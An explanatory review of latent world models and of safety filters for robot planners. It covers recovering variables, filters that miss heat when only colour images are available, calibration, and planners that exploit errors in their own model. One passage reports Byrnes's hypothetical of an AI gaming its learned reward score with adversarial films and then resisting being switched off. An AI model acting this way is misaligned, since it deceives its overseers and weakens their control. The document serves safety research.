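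Klindt's theorem uses pairs of views and no actions. Liu and colleagues use actions to remove the mixing, because different actions affect different variables in different ways. In their training method, A-JEPA, the predictor forecasts a probability distribution for each coordinate, given the previous state and the action. A second term keeps the vectors from losing information. The true variables need not be Gaussian in the general theorem, but the image must determine them completely.

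For d variables, the theorem also requires at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, so two variables need 5 actions and 192 need 385. In the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues tested, the actions must change both the expected next value of each variable and the amount of noise around it. Recovery got worse when actions could change only one of these.

This condition fails for any variable that the robot's actions don't affect, because such a variable behaves the same way under every action. A visitor walking through the kitchen may be close to such a case, since the robot can do little to change where the visitor will be a fraction of a second later. This is a problem for guardrails, because the theorem covers the robot's own arm and the pans it moves better than the people it must avoid.

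Liu and colleagues measured recovery by matching each learned coordinate with one true variable and averaging the rank correlations, so a score of 1 means every coordinate consistently rises or falls with its own variable. In simulated systems, the score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. It stayed between about 0.90 and 0.96 with five to ten variables, but fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as the researchers removed parts of the observation. A-JEPA also scored higher than LeWorldModel-style training and PLDM, another JEPA world model, on four visual control tasks, including Push-T and Reacher.

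PLDM's result on one of these tasks, OGB, shows why a readout score can't replace this measure. A nonlinear readout recovered the full state with an R² of 0.989, but the matching score was only 0.485. The representation contained nearly all the information about the state, but mixed it across the coordinates. An engineer with labels could still extract temperature from such a representation, but putting a limit on a single coordinate would repeat the mistake with h₁.

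A-JEPA may be hard to tune without knowing the true values of the variables. In simulation, the matching score depended sharply on the weight given to the prediction part of the two-part training loss. The score was low when that weight was below half, peaked at 0.948 when it was near 0.51, and declined gradually at higher weights. To choose the weight by this score in a real kitchen, engineers would have to measure those true values.

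Even after perfect recovery, an engineer has some work left before writing a limit on temperature. Suppose coordinate 7 is

h₇ = 1/(1 + e^(−z₁))

The engineer first has to discover that coordinate 7 holds temperature, by heating a pan while keeping everything else the same and seeing which coordinate changes. This also shows whether the coordinate rises or falls with heat. Then the engineer brings a pan to the limit of z₁ = 2, reads off h₇ = 0.88, and writes the rule "h₇ above 0.88 is too hot". Because h₇ always rises with temperature, this one reading sets the limit correctly for all pans. The rotated coordinates needed a readout with a weight for each coordinate.

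A distance in h₇, however, would no longer measure a difference in temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increases h₇ by 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases h₇ by only 0.03. A planner that used the latent distance would barely distinguish a very hot pan from an even hotter one. The engineer could correct for this by measuring the whole curve, but that takes many more readings than finding a single limit.

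| Cost | If training recovers the variables up to a rotation | If each coordinate is a stretched version of one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to a goal | keeps its meaning | needs a calibration curve for every coordinate |
| Limit on one variable | needs a fitted linear readout | needs the right coordinate, its direction and one threshold |
| Weighted sum of named variables | needs a readout for each variable | needs a calibration curve for each variable |

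In both theorems, the world's variables may also differ from the quantities in a cost. The two-variable example treated distance from a person as a basic variable. In a real kitchen, the basic variables would more likely be the positions of the pan and the person, because those are what change from moment to moment. The distance between them is a nonlinear function of both positions. An engineer with Klindt's coordinates could fit linear readouts for the positions and then calculate the distance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear readout fitted directly to distance would work. With A-JEPA's coordinates, the engineer would have to calibrate the positions first. In both cases the written cost gets longer, but a person can read the extra terms.

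### Planning without nameable coordinates

A planner can work well even if nobody can name the coordinates of its latent state. Huang (2026) proves in *VJEPA* that the latent state of a probabilistic JEPA can be sufficient for optimal control, meaning that it contains everything from the past that would help the agent choose its actions. Any invertible transformation of such a state contains the same information, so a state can be sufficient even if no single coordinate represents a nameable quantity such as temperature.

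*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* connects errors in the learned representation to bad plans, also without assigning meanings to coordinates. It measures planning regret as the gap between the best plan's probability of ending at the goal and the chosen plan's. For a plan of T steps, the bound has the form

regret ≤ 2·T·c·√R

R measures the encoder and predictor's error in reproducing the true pattern of which states follow which, for the action where that error is largest. The factor c is larger when the starting state is rarer compared with the goal. If the goal is up to 100 times as common as the start, c is 10.

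Because the bound on regret depends on the square root of the error, halving the bound requires reducing the error to a quarter. For a ten-step plan with c = 1, if R is 0.0001, the chosen plan's chance of reaching the goal is at most 20 percentage points below the best plan's. If R is 0.01, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The proof uses a mathematically convenient substitute for the usual training loss, and for plans of more than one step it assumes that each action has a single certain outcome.

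The bound applies only to planners that minimise the distance to a goal, and regret depends only on where the plan ends. A plan that carries a hot pan past somebody's face and then reaches the table therefore has zero regret. A similar theorem for guardrails would need to cover every state along the way and include a correct "near-person" function to apply to each one.

The same theory describes a trade-off in the number of coordinates. With k coordinates, the best encoder and predictor keep the k strongest patterns linking one state to the next, and their unavoidable error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns they drop. Adding coordinates reduces this error but increases the error from limited training data. A pattern is weak when it helps little in predicting the next state. For example, the encoder could leave out a warning light that blinks at random, and the error bound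 would hardly change.

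## Whether the learned state contains what the cost is supposed to check

An encoder can leave out a light that blinks at random with little effect on a planner that only has to reach a goal, but a guardrail needs the light if it warns of a gas leak. LeCun's own account of a good representation allows for this conflict. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that a JEPA should keep as much information as possible about its input but drop whatever it cannot predict. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without the position or velocity of any molecule. An engineer could use this abstraction to write a readable limit on pressure, but not a cost that keeps one particular molecule away from a valve.

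A cost function can't detect a detail that the latent state leaves out. If a lit hob and a cold one produce the same latent state, every cost function computed from that state gives them the same score. Suppose 100 scenes produce that state and the hob is lit in 10 of them. Engineers then have to choose between a rule that accepts the state and misses the 10 lit hobs, and a rule that rejects it and raises 90 false alarms.

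LeCun's criterion has a fair defence. If nothing about a hazard is predictable, no planner can plan to avoid it, whatever the representation. Many hazards also have effects that a world model has to forecast anyway. A hot pan melts butter, for example, so a model that tracks heat will forecast the butter better.

The defence is weaker for things that are present now but whose next move is unpredictable. A robot carrying a hot pan should slow down for a dog in the doorway, whichever way the dog then goes. LeCun's criterion allows an encoder to keep the dog's presence and drop its future path, but training determines what the encoder keeps. A small or rare hazard adds little to the average prediction error, so the encoder may drop it. Encoders do lose information in training, as happened with the force reading in Tan and colleagues' robot recordings.

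LeCun also expects the higher levels of a hierarchical planner to drop more detail so that they can predict further ahead, and he wants guardrails at every level. A top-level plan such as "cool the pan, then serve" may not specify the pan's temperature. The planner could then check a temperature limit only at a lower level, after settling on the overall plan.

### A safety filter over latent states

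Robotics researchers have built guardrails over latent states, though not inside LeCun's architecture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one, called a latent safety filter. A separate controller, such as a trained policy or a person with a joystick, proposes each action, and the filter either allows it or replaces it.

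The filter starts with a failure classifier, ℓ(z). People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes ℓ above zero for safe images and below zero for failed ones. A failed image shows harm that has already happened, such as sweets lying on a table.

By then it is too late to act, so the filter also needs a value function, which looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach }

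Here z′ is the next state that the world model predicts, so V(z) is the lowest classifier output along the best future available from z. Suppose a robot is tilting a tray with a glass on it, and ℓ is 0.6. If the robot keeps tilting, the next outputs are 0.2 and −0.3. If it levels the tray, they are 0.4 and 0.5. Levelling the tray is better, and the lowest output along that path is 0.4, so V is 0.4. Now suppose the robot keeps tilting and the glass starts to topple. The glass hasn't fallen yet, so ℓ is still 0.2, but every action now leads to −0.3, so V is −0.3.

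An exact calculation is impractical when z has hundreds of coordinates. Nakamura and colleagues instead train an approximate value function by reinforcement learning, entirely on futures rolled out in the world model, which they call its imagination. The same training produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. While the robot works, the filter applies one rule:

if V(ẑ[t+1]) > ε, carry out the proposed action; otherwise, carry out the fallback action

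In theory ε can be zero. The experiments used 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors in the learned parts.

The rule "stay above zero" is very easy to read. It works as a constraint rather than a weighted term because it applies to the minimum over the plan, so a safe stretch later can't make up for one failed state. But the classifier learns what zero means from labelled images, and it can only draw that boundary using information the latent state contains.

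### Cars, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle. The true answer can be computed in this setting, so they could compare a filter that worked from images with one that received the car's exact position. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it 240 times and the position-based filter 246 times.

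In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a constraint that is hard to write as a limit on distance. In one sequence that ended with both red blocks on the table, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28. The value function went negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe lifts from 64% to 80%.

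The third task used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag safely, and 150 of spills. Nakamura and colleagues paired the filter with a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and four times with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet.

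The same filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. In one case it intervened before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the predictor had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

A test with the simulated car shows that the meaning of zero depends on the training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe whenever the car could escape only by turning right, even though the car was able to turn right. They write that the filter can guarantee only a best effort to avoid failure in the robot's "representation of the world".

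### A car that avoids seeing the burn

In all of these tasks, a person looking at the camera image could tell when a failure had happened. A person can't judge heat that way. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses heat to test how a latent safety filter behaves when its sensors don't show the variable it is meant to limit.

Kim and colleagues simulate a small vehicle that heats up on a round hot plate and cools down twice as fast off it. Heat runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 counts as a failure. An infrared camera shows the vehicle's heat directly as brightness. An ordinary colour camera shows no sign of the heat while the vehicle is on the plate. If the vehicle has overheated, it looks burnt once it drives off and stays that way after it cools. They compare this to toast, whose underside you see only when you flip it.

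One world model learned from the colour images and another from both the colour and infrared images, using the same 4,000 random drives. Each model had a safety filter built on it. When a cool vehicle started at rest on the hot plate, the filter with infrared drove it off before it overheated, while the colour-only filter kept it there until it burned.

The colour-only filter had followed its rule. In its training data, the visible signs of a burn appeared only after a vehicle left the plate, so its classifier could recognise a failure only then. Staying on the plate therefore kept the predicted states' scores above zero. The failure labels were correct, because the simulator computed them from the true heat. An auditor who read the rule, checked the labels and recomputed every score would have found no mistake.

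### A pan of wax

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm could move only up and down, so it could stop the wax overheating only by lifting the pan. They labelled a moment as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. By then some of the wax had usually melted visibly, so the colour images also contained some evidence of the failure.

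Before running the filters, they measured how much each camera revealed about the label. For a label Y and an encoded image X, they estimated

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a moment is safe, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty remaining once the encoded image is known. A score of 0 means the encoded image provides no information about the safety label, and 1 means it determines the label. The estimate comes from a linear readout, so it is a lower bound.

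| | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: share of uncertainty removed | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Vehicle: classification accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| Wax: share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax: classification accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |

The colour camera removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty, although its accuracy looks nearly adequate. Most moments are safe, so a readout can score well on accuracy without detecting much danger. The results for wax come from only four test recordings, and infrared was bound to do well on them because the labels came from infrared.

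Testing on a single image is harsh, though, because these world models were versions of Dreamer, which carries information forward from earlier images and actions. The latent state could in principle track how long the pan had been on the heat. Kim and colleagues gave each model five steps of history and checked its failure classifier on the wax recordings. The table gives the percentage of moments in each category. The last row is for a model they trained differently as a remedy.

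| Model | Safe, accepted | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Unsafe, flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 76.7 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 10.2 | 0.921 |
| Colour and infrared | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.999 |
| Colour, with infrared in training | 82.1 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 0.955 |

F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The colour-only model scores 0.921, lower than the 0.946 a classifier would get by calling every moment in the same recordings safe. The individual columns are more useful than F1 because they show that the colour-only model missed no failures but raised many false alarms, so someone might take it for a cautious guardrail.

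The colour-only filter performed poorly on the real arm. Kim and colleagues ran each filter 20 times with a controller that held the pan over the hotplate. The filter with infrared consistently lifted the pan, usually just before the wax reached the limit, while the colour-only filter lifted it in only 3 trials. The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy failed to choose the right action. When Kim and colleagues decoded its model's forecasts, the model wrongly predicted overheating even if the arm lifted the pan, which was the only way to prevent it. Lifting therefore appeared no safer than staying.

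The 85% is the share of trials in which the arm didn't lift the pan, which may differ from the share in which the wax overheated. A trial ended when the arm had lifted the pan safely or when the filter's own classifier reported a failure, so a false alarm from the colour-only classifier could have ended a trial early. With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the colour-only filter's lift rate is 4% to 39%, still far below the other filters' rates.

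Dreamer learns by reconstructing its camera images, which trains it to keep what they show. Kim and colleagues also let the classifier's training adjust the whole world model, so the failure labels could shape the encoder. The colour-only model still failed because the colour images held too little information about heat. A JEPA could fail the same way, and it could also drop details its camera did show.

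### Learning about heat without measuring it

The simplest remedy is to add the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper one for robots that will have only a colour camera in use. During training, the encoder received only colour images, but the model had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images, so it had to learn how heat depends on what the arm has been doing.

The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A single colour image gave the model no more information about heat than before (the share of uncertainty removed was 0.15), so the improvement came from how the model used history and forecast the effects of actions. It had learned that lifting the pan leads to a safe state, but it still estimated the wax's current temperature poorly, and the filter intervened over a wide range of temperatures, mostly earlier than necessary.

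The robot has no infrared camera, so the infrared picture an auditor decodes from this model's latent state is inferred from recent events. If somebody had preheated the pan before the robot arrived, those events would not reveal it, and the picture could show a cool pan. A term such as "3 × hot(s)" would then penalize the heat that usually follows such events in the training recordings.

When a robot can't observe a variable, engineers can also make the filter more cautious by a measured amount. Kim and colleagues did this in a rice-pouring task with an opaque bottle. The camera couldn't show whether there was rice inside, but a touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication. Before each short sequence of actions, the world model estimated the chance of a spill, and the filter stopped the arm if the highest estimate reached a threshold. Using 50 recordings, they set the threshold so that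 at most 12% of the sequences that would cause a spill could get through. The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 with the camera alone.

The written rules for the two robots differ only in that number. The lower threshold compensates for missing information by stopping the arm on weak evidence. The 12% limit holds only if the robot's later tasks resemble the recordings used to set it.

### Failures specified by a photograph

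A failure classifier has to learn about each kind of failure in advance. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify one with a photograph while the robot is in use. The encoder turns the photograph into a vector z_c, and the filter counts a state as failed if it is too similar:

similarity(P(z), P(z_c)) ≥ threshold

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. P is the projector, a small network that people train with labelled examples so that similarity follows the quantity they care about. In a car simulation, that quantity was the distance between two positions.

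The filter passed 48% of unsafe states as safe when Agrawal and colleagues compared the raw latent vectors, and 8% when they used the projector. The meaning of "too similar to the photograph" comes from the projector's labels, although it sounds like a rule anybody could check. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush, the labels recorded only where the chocolates were. A photograph of chocolates in a forbidden area therefore meant that the robot should keep chocolates out of that area, and the position of the brush in the picture was not supposed to matter.

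In one comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a filter on the projected vectors instead of the full latent states, and the share of runs that stayed safe fell from 92% to 50%. The projector had learned to keep the car's position and discard its heading, because only position affected the similarity score. Position is enough to determine whether a car has entered the forbidden area, but whether it can still turn away depends on its heading. An auditor who had tested only the failure check would therefore have approved a representation that lacked a detail the guardrail needs.

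The threshold needs a meaning too. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off that misses no more than a chosen share of similar cases. They first define when two states count as the same failure, for example when the car's positions are within 0.5 metres of each other. With 999 pairs that meet this definition and an allowed miss rate of 10%, they would rank the pairs from most to least similar and put the threshold at the 900th. A new pair of the same kind would then pass the threshold at least 90% of the time.

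Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the simulated car's filter for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, so the threshold controlled the distance without retraining. Between 8% and 12% of runs still ended in failure. The calibration guarantee covers the similarity between two images. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the value function, assuming that its learning errors are small.

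### When the size of the output means little

An uncalibrated classifier's output can be a misleading safety margin, because a state scored 0.9 may not be safer than one scored 0.5. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The training labels record only whether a state is safe or failed, not how close a safe state came to failing. Training therefore rewards a classifier for putting each state on the correct side of zero, and its outputs tend to sit near the top or bottom of their range, with a sudden jump in between.

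A made-up classifier for a pan with an 80°C limit illustrates the problem. The last column shows a smooth margin that falls steadily as the pan gets hotter.

| Pan | Classifier output | Smooth margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 70°C | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 79°C | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 81°C | −0.90 | −0.02 |

Both columns have the correct sign in every row. But suppose an engineer uses the classifier in a weighted cost, 3 × (1 − ℓ) + 0.1 × energy. Heating the pan from 20°C to 79°C adds only 0.27 to the cost, so the planner would accept it to save 3 units of charge. With the smooth margin, the same heating adds about 2.95, so the planner would accept it only to save about 30 units. The weight on safety is 3 in both cases, so someone reading the formula would not see this difference.

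Nakamura and colleagues needed values whose sizes were meaningful for a gentler filter, based on a control barrier function. The filter searches for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the next value at or above a set fraction of the present one. With a fraction of 0.85 and a present value of 0.8, the next value must be at least 0.68. If the values barely change until the last moment, nearly every action meets this condition, and the filter can't distinguish the actions that lead towards trouble.

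They also prove a limit on how steep the value function can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ·L_f) }

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the classifier, γ is the discount on later steps, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The result requires γ·L_f to be below 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the value function can be at most 1.82 times as steep as the classifier. This upper limit shows that a smooth classifier is enough to make the value function smooth. Nakamura and colleagues take it to mean that a smooth classifier is required, but the limit doesn't establish that, so the evidence that a steep classifier causes trouble comes from their experiments.

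Their remedy needs no extra labels. They draw a straight line in latent space between a safe state and a failed one, and penalise the classifier when its slope along the line departs from a chosen value. On a simulated car, this cut the largest change in output between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17. The sign of the output was about as reliable before the change as after it, with F1 scores of 0.981 and 0.991.

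The next experiment used the open bag of Skittles again, with a policy whose grasps were sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. The table gives the results for three starting positions, with 20 trials each.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
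| Barrier, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the sign was good enough for safety in this task. Smoothness determined whether the robot stopped or found a safe way to finish.

Even a smooth output can't be read directly as a margin in physical units, because the penalty sets the slope per unit of latent distance, and equal latent distances can correspond to very different changes in temperature. Converting an output of 0.4 to degrees would require a calibration curve, as it does for A-JEPA's stretched coordinates.

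## Whether a cost keeps its meaning on the futures a planner searches for

A planner scores thousands of candidate plans and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. That plan may score low because it is good, or because the predictor or a readout underestimated its cost. Underestimates are therefore more common among the plans a robot carries out than among the recorded states engineers used for testing, even if a heat readout's errors on thousands of those states were small and averaged zero.

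Suppose the kitchen robot's search finds many plans that leave the pan at full heat. Each has a true cost of 4.8, like plan B, but its computed cost includes an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Plan A, which cools the pan at the tap, has a true cost of 3.4, and its computed cost is exact.

| Hot-pan plans in the search | Lowest score among them, on average | True cost of that plan | Chance that it beats plan A |
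|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.8 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.03 | 4.8 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 4.8 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 3.18 | 4.8 | 92% |

With 10 plans, the lowest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost, and with 1,000 it is 3.24 below. The scoring is equally accurate in both cases, but a longer search makes the robot more likely to carry a hot pan to the table, because each extra plan is another chance of a large underestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

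Real candidates also differ in their true costs, so some plans are better than others. If the true costs have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5, then on average 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 80% of the difference between two scores reflects a difference in true cost. But as the search discards bad plans, the true costs of the remaining ones become more alike. If their standard deviation falls to 0.4, the share drops to 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.5²) = 39%, and the search is choosing between plans mostly on the basis of error.

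These figures assume independent errors. A world model tends to make similar errors on similar plans, so 1,000 candidates give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of an error. But the cross-entropy method samples each new batch near the lowest-scoring candidates, so it draws more candidates wherever the model underestimates the cost.

### Byrnes's two generalisation problems

Learned parts other than the predictor can also be wrong. Byrnes describes two generalisation problems in LeCun's design. The first affects a learned score inside the intrinsic cost, such as the frozen network that Byrnes imagines engineers training on people's ratings of video frames, because the robot will meet scenes unlike any that people rated. The second affects the critic, which learns from the intrinsic costs the robot has already experienced and then has to evaluate plans unlike any the robot has tried.

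Many trained networks do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Byrnes thinks these two cases are worse because they are adversarial, "with the adversary being the AI itself". He imagines a robot whose frozen network gives a good score to films of happy people. The robot starts making its own films, and while adjusting settings in an editing program it finds a texture that makes the score extremely good but has nothing to do with anyone's happiness. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The robot might then have a reason to stop people from switching the film off.

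With the critic, the planner searches among predicted futures. An AI that could invent new technology could consider plans that might change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic wrongly gives one of these plans a very low cost, a search through all of them is likely to find it. Byrnes remarks that the AI would see such a plan as a clever and original solution, though people would see it as exploiting a flaw in the critic.

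Someone reading a log could find the critic's error afterwards, because the intrinsic cost that followed would be higher than the critic had estimated. But they could find the problem with the film only if they knew what the score was meant to measure, because the robot predicted a low intrinsic cost and then got one.

Both examples are hypothetical. Experiments so far mostly concern errors in the predictor, or in value functions that engineers trained on its forecasts.

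### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the standard search on released world models and, after each round, executed the current plan in a simulator from the original starting point. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's planner solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. Its success rate fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through all 30 rounds of the standard search.

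Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. Among problems that an earlier plan had solved, they counted how many the final plan failed. For DINO-WM on Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of these problems with the cross-entropy method and 68% with MPPI, another method that samples candidates. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM lost none on Push-T or in a maze, so an auditor can't assume that a world model is safe to search on one task because it is safe on another.

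The cause on Wall was a fault in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore predicted half the true change in position, and the search found plans with oversized actions that worked only in the model's predictions. The model's average error on held-out data looked normal. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

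Keeping actions within the range of the training data was less effective. It lowered the share on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% for LeWorldModel on Cube, where the misleading plans combined ordinary actions into sequences the model mispredicted.

To see what the search was selecting for, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from one round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20. This matches the calculation in which the candidates become more alike. The simpler calculation, in which the plans are equally bad, fits less well because tripling the number of candidates in each round had no significant effect.

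Most published success rates come from agents that replan as they go, which can hide the problem. The standard Wall test stops each search after 10 rounds but allows further plans, and the cross-entropy method solves 88% of the tasks by its second plan. Replanning is little help when the first plan causes harm that a later one can't undo, such as burning someone.

LeCun's full design plans at several levels, and each level needs its own predictor. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites work on a two-level LeWorldModel in which the search exploited the high-level predictor.

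### Training the world model against the search

Some planners follow the gradient of the cost instead of sampling candidates. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, measured how far this leads a planner astray:

gap = (distance to the goal after carrying out the plan) − (distance that the model predicted)

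The true and predicted distances are both squared distances in latent space, and the true one is computed by encoding the simulator's final image. On 50 maze problems, the gradient-based search lowered the predicted distance but not the true one, so the gap between them grew. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap. Tian and colleagues' maze result agrees with this, but their Wall results show that the cross-entropy method can also exploit errors.

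Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they ran the planner's own plans in a simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data, and trained the predictor again. The other, adversarial training, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for the small changes to the latent state and the action that most increase the predictor's error. It then trains the predictor to forecast the recorded next state despite those changes:

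minimise the average of max ‖Pred(s + δ, a + η) − s_next‖², over small δ and η

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient search, original model | With the planner's own plans added | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

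Adding the planner's own plans helped only in the maze, and even there the gap did not shrink. Adversarial training helped on all three tasks and narrowed the gap. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues attribute this to a smoother cost surface with fewer false low points. Planning can get worse if the adversarial changes are too large, so their size needs careful tuning.

### Penalising unfamiliar futures

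An obvious reply to Byrnes is to penalize unfamiliar states, which would keep the search where the learned parts are accurate. He sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in this but doesn't know how to turn it into a plausible plan. He says the most obvious versions would also cripple the AI's ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research. LeCun's intrinsic drives include curiosity, which lowers the cost of new situations, so the penalty would work against it. Engineers could reduce the penalty until the robot became useful again, but they would not know whether the remaining penalty was enough to keep it safe.

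Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested a penalty of this kind in a latent safety filter, which overrides a robot's actions when they would lead to failure. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model forecast a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot in a later image. A filter that relied on these forecasts would have allowed the drive.

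To detect such forecasts, Seo and colleagues trained several predictors on the same data, each from different starting weights. The predictors should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so their disagreement gives an uncertainty u for each predicted step. The measure leaves out the randomness that each predictor already expects, so a noisy but familiar event does not count as unfamiliar. The filter then replaces the failure classifier's output ℓ with

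ℓ′ = min{ ℓ, κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. A negative ℓ′ means failure, so the filter treats a state as failed if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Seo and colleagues set ε using held-out recordings, so that familiar steps would rarely exceed it.

In one test, where the car's training data contained no failures, the filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar caught 56% of the unsafe states, because a world model can forecast a familiar-looking state even after an unfamiliar action. When Seo and colleagues raised the filter's threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 95% to 43%.

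A harder simulated task required a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement between predictors | 72% | 20% | 8% |
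| Known failures and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Byrnes's objection applies on a small scale to the filter in the last row. It allowed slightly fewer failures than the filter above it, but the robot could not finish more than a quarter of its runs. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Adding the disagreement measure again reduced failures.

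*Skill-JEPA* (2026) restricts the search differently, by adding a network that turns the planner's samples into realistic action sequences, so that they fall where the world model has training data. The planner's cost contains no penalty for unfamiliar plans, because the restriction is in how the planner generates its candidates.

### Errors on which all the predictors agree

Disagreement between predictors reveals an error only if they make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The predictors had all learned the normal speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

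Cao and Bansal also tested a filter that compares the value function's estimate for a state with one based on the next state. This comparison missed the error for several steps, and the car crashed. The value function had learned from the same wrong forecasts, so its estimates agreed with one another. An engineer who compared LeCun's critic only with its own later estimates could miss an error in the same way.

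Their own method compares each forecast with the latent state that the encoder produces when the moment arrives. The sizes of past errors set a radius q around the next forecast, and the filter uses the worst safety value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = the lowest V(z) for any z within distance q of ẑ

The radius is a percentile of the past errors. With Cao and Bansal's settings, an error larger than q raises the percentile by four points, for example from the 80th to the 84th, and an error within q lowers it by one. The filter therefore becomes more cautious after a series of bad forecasts and less cautious after a series of good ones. The radius has a fixed maximum.

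The test used a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four filters was run on replays of 20 failed and 20 successful sequences in three conditions, for 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed sequences. When the world model received out-of-date images, the paper's own filter rescued twice as many as the next best.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the conditions after training, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

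Cao and Bansal's filter can react only after forecasts have started to go wrong, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety. *AdaJEPA* (2026) also learns from what happened after a forecast, but it updates the world model itself on each observed step before planning again.

### Telling a good plan from an exploited error

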